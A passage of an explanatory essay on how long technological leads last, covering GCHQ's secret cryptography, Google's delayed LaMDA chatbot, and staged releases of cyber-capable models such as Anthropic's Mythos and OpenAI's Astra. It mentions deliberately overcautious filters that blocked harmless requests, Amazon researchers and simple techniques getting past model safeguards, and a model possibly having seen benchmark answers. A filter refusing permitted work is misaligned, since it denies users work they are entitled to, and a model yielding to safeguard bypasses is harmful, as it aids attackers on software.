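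Combining Mansfield's two results gives a rough estimate of how short a lead could be. Suppose a firm spends 36 months developing a product, and a rival hears about the decision after 12 to 18 months. If the rival starts immediately and takes 70% as long, or about 25 months, it will finish 37 to 43 months after the leader began, only one to seven months behind.

In practice, the lead would often be longer. Many rivals wait to see whether a product succeeds before copying it, and a rival that starts before the product is released has no finished version to take apart. The 70% figure comes from copies of products already on the market, so it probably understates how long it takes to copy one that is still secret.

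Rivals also began entering new markets much sooner over the twentieth century. Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort studied 46 major new products in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry* (2001). The time between a product's first commercial sale and the entry of competitors fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute the change largely to knowledge and skilled workers moving more easily between firms, and to growth in the number of firms able to enter.

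These figures don't measure how long a firm could keep a product secret, because they count from when the innovator began selling. The sample also consists of important products that attracted competitors. A product nobody wanted would have attracted few, even if it was easy to copy.

### The secret invention of public-key cryptography

Even perfect secrecy cannot stop rivals from making the same discovery. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997. By then, others had invented it independently and it was in wide use.

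Before public-key cryptography, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and anyone who intercepted it could read the messages. A public-key system uses two related keys. The recipient publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other secret, which is needed to decrypt it.

James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, showed in 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. He said he was partly inspired by a wartime Bell telephone report about hiding a conversation in noise. The person receiving the call would add the noise to the line and then subtract it, so the caller did not need to know any secret. Ellis could not find a practical way to do something similar for written messages, and for more than three years neither could his colleagues.

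In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, found a way to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, multiplies them together and publishes the result. Anyone can use this product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires knowing the two primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody knew a fast way to recover them from a large enough product. Early in 1974 Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

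GCHQ thought these methods were impractical with the computers of the time and did not use them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who were working on the same problem at Stanford University, published the general idea of public-key cryptography and a method like Williamson's in 1976. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a system very similar to Cocks's. It became known as RSA, after their initials. None of the five knew about GCHQ's work.

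GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the general idea and about three on the practical methods. Its work stayed secret for much longer, but that did not preserve its lead. Independent inventors do not always catch up so quickly. If a secret agency has discovered something that nobody else has, the discovery may still be secret, so this case has the same selection problem as the famous business failures.

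### How the number of rivals shortens a lead

A simple formula shows why a leader should care about how many rivals it has as well as how good they are. Suppose *n* rivals are trying to match the leader. Each has the same constant chance rate *r* of succeeding per month, and none affects the others. Their combined rate is *nr*, so the chance that nobody has matched the leader after *t* months is:

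*P(no match by month t) = e^(−nrt)*

Adding up this probability over all future months gives the expected wait for the first match:

*expected wait = 1/(nr) months*

If *r* is 1/24, a single rival will take 24 months on average. With six rivals, the expected wait for the first match is 1 ÷ (6 × 1/24), or four months.

| Number of rivals | Expected wait for first match | Chance the lead lasts over a year |
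|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 24 months | 61% |
| 2 | 12 months | 37% |
| 6 | 4 months | 5% |

The individual rivals are no faster in the last row than in the first, but with more of them, it is more likely that one will catch up early. The slowest of the six would still take almost five years on average. That delay does not help a leader trying to keep a technology to itself, because customers need only one other company to sell it. Each additional rival shortens the expected wait by less than the one before. Adding a second shortens it by 12 months, while adding a sixth shortens it by less than one.

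The formula can exaggerate this effect because it assumes that a rival is as likely to succeed in its first month as in its twentieth. Real development usually takes some minimum time. If each rival instead needed between 20 and 28 months, with every time in that range equally likely, a single rival would still take 24 months on average, but the first of six would take about 21. More rivals make a large difference only when their finishing times vary a lot.

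Rivals also differ in ability, so one can add their separate rates instead of multiplying one rate by *n*. A strong rival with a rate of 1/6 a month and five weak ones with rates of 1/60 each have a combined rate of 1/4, so the expected wait is again four months. If the strong rival gives up, the expected wait rises to 12 months, even though the number of rivals falls only from six to five.

Rivals are also not always independent. They may all be waiting for the same component, as makers of digital cameras waited for cheap memory, in which case a sixth rival makes little difference. They may also agree not to compete. Saunders and Levine describe an international cartel of light-bulb makers that divided up markets and limited how long bulbs lasted. If the firms best placed to sell something better have all agreed not to, there may be no race to which the formula applies.

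Rivals can also catch up faster once they learn that something is possible, because they can justify spending more on a problem they know has a solution. For example, Ellis's idea for public-key cryptography circulated inside GCHQ for more than three years before Cocks found a practical system. After Diffie and Hellman published their idea in November 1976, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman needed only about five months to find RSA. By then, many more people knew about the problem and what a solution should do.

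In the example with six rivals, news that doubled each one's rate would cut the expected wait from four months to two. If the news also led six more rivals to join, the wait would fall to one month. A leader can delay this by saying nothing, but Mansfield's findings suggest that rivals often hear about a project anyway. AI companies' leads tend to last months, so they have little time to spare if a project leaks.

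The formula also assumes that the leader's invention doesn't change. If the leader keeps improving its technology, rivals may match what it had four months ago and still be behind. The leader can then stay ahead for years, even though it cannot keep any one version to itself for long.

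## Did Google repeat the pattern with its language models?

Google published the method behind modern chatbots in 2017, unlike GCHQ, which kept its cryptography secret and still lost its lead. But for years Google did not let the public use the chatbots it had built with that method. OpenAI, then a far smaller company, used the method to build ChatGPT and reached a mass audience first. Google's experience was similar to Xerox's with the personal computer, except that Google recovered.

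### From the Transformer to LaMDA

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, called the Transformer, as a better way to translate between languages. A Transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers according to the other words in the text, giving the most relevant words the most weight. Earlier systems had to process a sentence one word at a time, but a Transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, so it trains much faster on chips that do many calculations in parallel.

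The largest version took three and a half days to train on eight chips. It beat every earlier single system at translating English into French, using less than a quarter of the computation comparable systems needed. Google released the code as well as the paper. OpenAI's GPT-3 used the same design, according to Google's May 2021 announcement, *LaMDA*.

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, had meanwhile started a chatbot called Meena as a side project. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether each of its replies made sense and was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two questions, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best other chatbot tested.

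Adiwardana and Luong (2020) explained in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that Google was not offering even a research demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. But Google was not hiding the research from its future rival. Adiwardana and Luong thanked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, for comments on a draft of the paper.

The fullest account of what happened inside Google is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, an early 2023 Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business that relies heavily on unnamed insiders. The team behind Google's chatbot Meena wanted at least a limited release. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Meena until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

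Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's eight inventors, then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed two recorded conversations in which it answered questions, as if it were Pluto in one and a paper aeroplane in the other. The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. LaMDA drafted several replies, filtered out unsafe ones, checked claims against outside sources and chose the best remaining reply.

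LaMDA was still unreliable. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues found in *LaMDA* (2022) that making the model larger improved the quality of its conversation but did much less for its safety and accuracy. Extra training improved both, but the model still fell short of people. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) described the safety work as "very early".

By then De Freitas and Shazeer had left. They had tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and had asked Google to demonstrate it publicly. Pichai personally asked them to stay but did not promise to release it. In late 2021 they founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

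In 2022 Google offered a few narrow demonstrations of LaMDA through its AI Test Kitchen app. In one, Google (2022) promised an open-ended conversation "about dogs and only dogs". Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company had considered a broader release that May but dropped it after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused internal controversy. Google later fired him for publishing his conversations with LaMDA and said his concerns had no merit.

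### ChatGPT and the rush to launch Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it passed a million users within days. At a Google staff meeting in December, one of the most popular questions was whether the company had missed an opportunity, since LaMDA had existed for a while. Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business.

On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on a lightweight version of LaMDA, and opened it first to a small group of testers. The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Bard then made a factual error in publicity material, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost nearly $100 billion of market value in a day, according to *Google rushed bard announcement report*. One employee called the launch "rushed, botched, and myopic" in a post that many colleagues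 endorsed.

The reaction lends some support to managers' earlier argument that Google had more to lose from mistakes than a start-up did. Microsoft's demonstration contained factual errors too. But investors may have worried less about one wrong answer than about signs that Google had fallen behind. Another employee wrote that launching Bard "in a panic validated the market's fear about us".

Google had improved LaMDA's accuracy and safety over the years, but it also lowered its standard for release. Google said that, given the excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if Bard wasn't perfect. It could therefore have released an imperfect chatbot earlier, at least to a small group of outside users.

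### Which explanations for the delay have good evidence?

Google's executives said they were worried about errors and the company's reputation. At the December meeting, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff that the models "can make stuff up", for example that elephants lay the largest eggs. He said Google faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and had to move more cautiously, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022). *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) reported that James Manyika, another senior executive, spoke the same month of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

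Google had raised the same problems in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT's success gave its executives an obvious reason to present the delay as prudence. In 2025, its co-founder Sergey Brin gave a less flattering version of the same explanation. He said Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*.

Brin also said that Google had underinvested after the Transformer paper and had not taken the technology seriously enough (Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025)). By this account, Google's leaders were cautious about chatbots partly because they did not see how valuable the technology would become.

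The evidence that Google was protecting its search advertising is weaker. Advertising next to search results brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, and a chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for ads. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that executives feared for this business. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind who had left Google, said the company's leaders "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams and business models" (*Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a news report from May 2023). Protecting this revenue is a plausible motive, but none of the executives quoted above gave it as a reason.

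The cost-per-query explanation is even weaker. Neuron Makers, an anonymous history of the field, argues that a chatbot's answer cost far more to produce than a page of links, but its account of Google's motives is a later inference. The extra cost could still have been large. Stanford University's president, Jonathan Levin, said in 2025 that Google handled 10 million searches a minute. At that rate, an extra cent per search would have added about $53 billion a year.

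But cost and advertising are weaker reasons for refusing a small demonstration than for not turning the whole search engine into a chatbot. Letting a few thousand people try Meena would have cost little and taken almost no searches away from Google. It could still have embarrassed Google, as the chatbot Tay had embarrassed Microsoft in 2016 when users provoked it into supporting Hitler. Google's stated reasons therefore explain its early refusals better than cost and advertising do.

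### Did Google shelve a working product?

Google did not shelve its language models. It kept developing them and, as Dean told staff, used them "under the covers" in its products. But it held back its chatbots, and whether they were ready depends on what people wanted them for. A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between an interesting prototype and a product that people could safely use every day. Millions of people used ChatGPT even though it also made things up and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users not to rely on it "for anything important right now".

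Google seems to have held its chatbots to the standard people expected of its search engine. That was reasonable for a tool that would answer factual questions under Google's name, but many people also wanted help with writing or something to talk to. Like AT&T's managers with the answering machine, Google's leaders acted on a guess about their customers that they could have tested on a small scale.

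Suleyman has since made the claim quoted in the title of ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. LaMDA and ChatGPT were the same kind of product, but the public could not compare them before ChatGPT came out. Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI business, so he has some interest in making Google look slow. Meena, with 2.6 billion parameters, would have been a much weaker product than ChatGPT if Google had released it in 2020.

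### Did publishing or withholding cost Google more?

Google made two separate decisions that people often treat as one mistake. It published the Transformer method, which gave rivals the means to build chatbots. It also withheld its own chatbots out of caution, which let a rival reach the public first.

Publishing the Transformer helped OpenAI, which built its models on Google's design. If Google had kept the design secret, ChatGPT would probably not have appeared in 2022 in the form it did. But secrecy might not have protected Google for long. Other researchers already used attention, the technique of weighting words by their relevance, and "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, cited several attempts to avoid processing words one at a time. Someone else could well have found a similar design, though nobody can say how soon. Google's researchers could also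 have taken the idea to other companies, as PARC's did.

Google also gained from publishing the Transformer, because other groups improved on it and published some of their results, which Google could then use. AT&T's Jack Morton had hoped for the same benefit from licensing the transistor.

Google's publication of the Transformer doesn't explain why OpenAI reached the public first, because Google had the method all along. ChatGPT appeared more than five years after the Transformer paper and almost three years after Google announced its chatbot Meena, so Google had plenty of time to release an early chatbot, learn from its users and improve it. If Google had kept the method secret but remained just as reluctant to release a product, it might only have delayed for longer.

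Withholding the product therefore probably hurt Google more than publishing the method did, at least in the chatbot market. But each decision made the other more harmful, because a company that has published its method cannot count on having much time before someone else turns it into a product.

### How DeepMind tightened its publication rules

Google has since become quicker to release products and slower to publish research. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish papers (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

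The rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025)). A former researcher complained that the company now cared more about products than about sharing results for the public good, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

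A six-month embargo would have made little difference to the Transformer, because the paper would still have come out in December 2017, almost five years before ChatGPT. Such an embargo matters much more when leading companies are only months apart, because six months may be most of the time that a new technique is useful to its inventor.

The embargo applies to papers, though, not to what researchers know. Shazeer, who had returned to Google, left for OpenAI in June 2026. Altman said he had wanted to work with him since OpenAI began, and that it had taken "only" ten years (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic the same week.

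### What Google had that Xerox lacked

Up to 2022, Google's story looks a lot like Xerox's. In both cases, researchers at a rich company made a major invention, managers were slow to turn it into a product, and some of the researchers left to start their own company. The main difference is that Google already owned most of the complementary assets a chatbot needed.

Xerox's sales force was suited to selling copiers and laser printers, not cheap personal computers. Google, by contrast, could put a language model into products that billions of people already used and rent it to businesses through its cloud service. It also designed its own AI chips, and had trained the largest LaMDA model on 1,024 of them for almost two months. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* reported that the Gemini app, Bard's successor, had more than 950 million monthly users.

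Google was also able and willing to spend heavily to catch up, including on bringing back people it had lost. Character.AI had raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, but it struggled with the cost of running its models and with pressure over unsafe content. In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that brought Shazeer back as one of Gemini's technical leaders, according to Huxiu's *Transformer论文作者Noam Shazeer宣布加入OpenAI* (2026). He stayed for less than two years.

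Brin's return also helped. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" on recent projects. Xerox's research managers had to persuade executives who knew copiers, whereas Brin could understand the technology himself and, as Google's co-founder, had the authority to get it resources.

Google's market was also easier to re-enter than Xerox's. Xerox had little chance of displacing Adobe's PostScript once it became the standard. Someone who uses ChatGPT can try Gemini in a minute, so a latecomer with a better model can still win customers.

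Google's recovery has been uneven. Its Gemini 3 model beat all its rivals in late 2025, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Google then fell behind again, and its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed several release dates in 2026. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites a DeepMind engineer who blamed decisions from the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals moved ahead in coding. Google's existing business may therefore have distracted it a second time, though the evidence again comes from an unnamed insider.

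By the end of September 2026, Google was back among the top three, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a combined test of AI ability and scored 23 points more than Google's previous large model. Four weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Google gave both models to selected users before making them public.

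Carbon's lead lasted three weeks at most. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Carbon by 18 November, and Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked third. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that it went straight into the Gemini app, where it replaced Argon.

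## What happened when AI labs held back their strongest models?

Google kept LaMDA from the public largely because it made mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes held back models because they thought the models worked well enough to be dangerous.

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in the same style for several paragraphs. It worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam in bulk, so it published only a version less than a tenth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own model of the same size in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing to train it.

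OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months, but after six months the public had a close substitute, built by students who could work from the design in OpenAI's paper. Waiting cost OpenAI little because it was not selling GPT-2. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, perhaps because GPT-2 was never very dangerous or because the delay gave people time to prepare.

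Anthropic waited longer with the first version of its chatbot, Claude. It trained the model in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, because it did not want to speed up the field by showing what was possible. ChatGPT came out that November. Anthropic began offering Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By waiting about a year, Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, though Claude might not have caught on as ChatGPT did.

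### How Anthropic released Mythos in stages

The Mythos models of 2026 are a much better documented case. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's internal systems, so it first spent 24 hours checking how the model behaved, which it had not done with any earlier model.

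Tests then showed that Mythos Preview could, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. This ability could help defenders repair software or help criminals break into it. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

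Anthropic's leaders chose to restrict Mythos Preview and could have decided otherwise. The company has a policy that sets out which safety measures its models need, and it stated that this policy did not require it to withhold the model.

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It deliberately made the filters overcautious, so they also blocked many harmless requests. This annoyed customers but allowed the company to sell the model's other abilities.

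Amodei calls this a four-month delay. The dates are fifteen weeks apart, with six weeks before the restricted release and nine after it. Safety concerns probably explain only part of that time, because the February version was an early one and any new model needs some testing before it goes on sale. But even after the June release, the public still could not use the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

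Amodei said in a post of 21 October that the delay had probably erased much of Anthropic's several-month lead. Constantin reports that he was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's response to a row over a leaked AI safety bill. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. His claim is still plausible given how quickly rivals were improving.

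Anthropic might have lost less by selling Mythos Preview in April with filters that blocked almost all cybersecurity work. It would also have learned more about the model from many outside users. But it would have had to rely on filters it had not yet strengthened, when it believed no other model had the same abilities.

### The US government's restriction in June

The public had access to Fable 5 for only three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

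The government had not published the order when the models went offline, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so most of the details come from Anthropic. Other evidence supports the main facts. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Reuters saw the later letter that lifted the restrictions.

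Anthropic says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. By this account, the Amazon researchers had not reached any ability unique to Mythos.

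Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also interfered more often with ordinary programming. The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring the restrictions back.

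The order kept Anthropic from selling its best public model for 19 days. Anthropic probably lost less than 19 days in its race with OpenAI, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Altman complied but wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". But such American restrictions do not stop developers in China from releasing their own models.

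### How soon did OpenAI match Mythos?

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, and at first the two seemed about equally good at cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a difference when it gave them harder tasks. One task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

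Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Ten attempts are too few to measure the gap precisely, and no one was defending either network. AISI's shorter tasks were too easy for both models to help much in comparing them. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same with the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

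In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) combined about fifteen tests into a single index. It drew a trend line through the scores of leading models since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of the line each new model was. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead and GPT-5.5 about three, which gives Anthropic a lead of roughly four months over OpenAI. The estimate is rough because the plausible range was 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

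Epoch AI also explains why many people saw no gap. Some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so the scores hid the gap.

OpenAI seems to have caught up by August. Early that month, it was testing Astra, a model that later scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Mythos 5 had scored 78%. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did much better on those than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra was OpenAI's first model to match Mythos, OpenAI needed about four months from Anthropic's April announcement, or a little over five from the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos. GPT-5.6 Sol may have matched Mythos Preview sooner.

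### How far behind were open-weight models?

A rival that keeps its model's weights private, such as OpenAI, can add filters and ban users who misuse the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it publishes the weights, so the time defenders have to prepare also depends on how soon an open-weight model reaches the same level.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts this gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. AISI measures the gap by finding an older closed model that does about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. The best open-weight model in its July 2026 comparison was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On short tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated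 networks it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6. It compared the model's overall abilities with those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so a lead in cybersecurity may not be the same length as a lead in other areas.

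AISI warned that its figure did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, which had made an unusually large jump. A test that July of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, seemed to justify the warning. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

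Then, in mid-August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. Baptista and Chen, two journalists who covered the announcement, give the scores that Z.ai reported for its model and for Mythos 5:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
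| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

On three of the four measures, GLM-5.3 achieved between about half and 70% of what Mythos 5 did. The two models look equal on the fourth, CyberGym, but Epoch AI had already suspected that the best models were close to that test's maximum score. GLM-5.3 had come much closer to Mythos 5 than Kimi K3 had, but it had not fully caught up.

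Z.ai also held back its model, GLM-5.3, at first. It delayed publishing the weights because of the cyber risk and gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By late September it had released the model more widely. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

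Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, which makes its caution look far-sighted and a competitor look careless. Z.ai's scores suggest that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos rather than equal to it. But CAISI had also tested GLM-5.3 and ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity. The restricted release therefore gave defenders somewhat less than six months before a roughly comparable model became available without effective safeguards. Fasano and colleagues say the Glasswing partners used this time to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. A flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it, so the number found overstates how much safer the software became.

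### Did Anthropic exaggerate the danger?

Some critics thought the restriction was mostly publicity. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors that the model is very powerful. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the whole thing a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an article on a discussion forum. *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could get similar results.

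Epoch AI's review supports the critics on one of the model's two main skills, finding software flaws. Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance only in the other, working out how to exploit them. This matches Anthropic's own experiments, in which earlier models could rarely turn a flaw into an attack that ran the attacker's own code, whereas Mythos Preview often could.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded in the software of 21 large organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview appears to explain the rise, but Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used as examples,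 although recognising a known flaw is easier than discovering one.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its developers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was noticeably better than the earlier tools. Developers at Mozilla were more impressed and compared the model to elite security researchers. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. People therefore spent less time checking its results.

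LeCun was partly right about finding flaws, but the charge that Anthropic invented the danger is wrong, because the model it restricted was unusually good at exploiting them. The company may still have welcomed the publicity, and the test results cannot show whether safety or commercial motives mattered more to its leaders.

### Why Anthropic kept Model 2 to itself

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners after six weeks, but it had no plans to give any customer a later model, which it called only "Model 2". On 14 August 2026 it revealed in a 186-page report on the risks of its models that it had built Model 2 and that the model was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

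Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for programming, longer independent tasks and generating data, and had found it a "noticeable improvement" for many kinds of work. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic calling the model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Some accounts describe Model 2 as too dangerous to release. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives increased concern about misalignment and cybersecurity as the reason for withholding it. Misalignment means a model acts against its developer's intentions. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-written, and the entry does not represent the OECD's official view.

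Anthropic gave the news site Axios a more mundane explanation, saying that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of them. The confusion is easy to understand, because in the same report Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* treats the higher estimate and the lack of a release plan as separate points.

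A more plausible explanation than suppression is that Anthropic was already selling Fable 5, and a slightly better model may not have justified the work of preparing another release. Car makers also build prototypes that they never mean to sell, and they aren't accused of suppressing them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Anthropic's staff kept using this prototype in their daily work.

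Anthropic set no date for releasing Model 2, so customers might never use it. If the company's description was accurate, they were probably not missing much in August, but outsiders had no good way to check. Anthropic wrote that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", so it was less confident in its assessment of the risks than it had been in earlier reports.

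### OpenAI's delays to Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of one model and paused some of its training. A company that delays a release already has the model, and its staff may be able to use it, but when a company delays training, not even the company has the better model yet.

The release delay began with a test result. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level in its safety policy that calls for stronger protection even during development. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before. It tightened security around the model and stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

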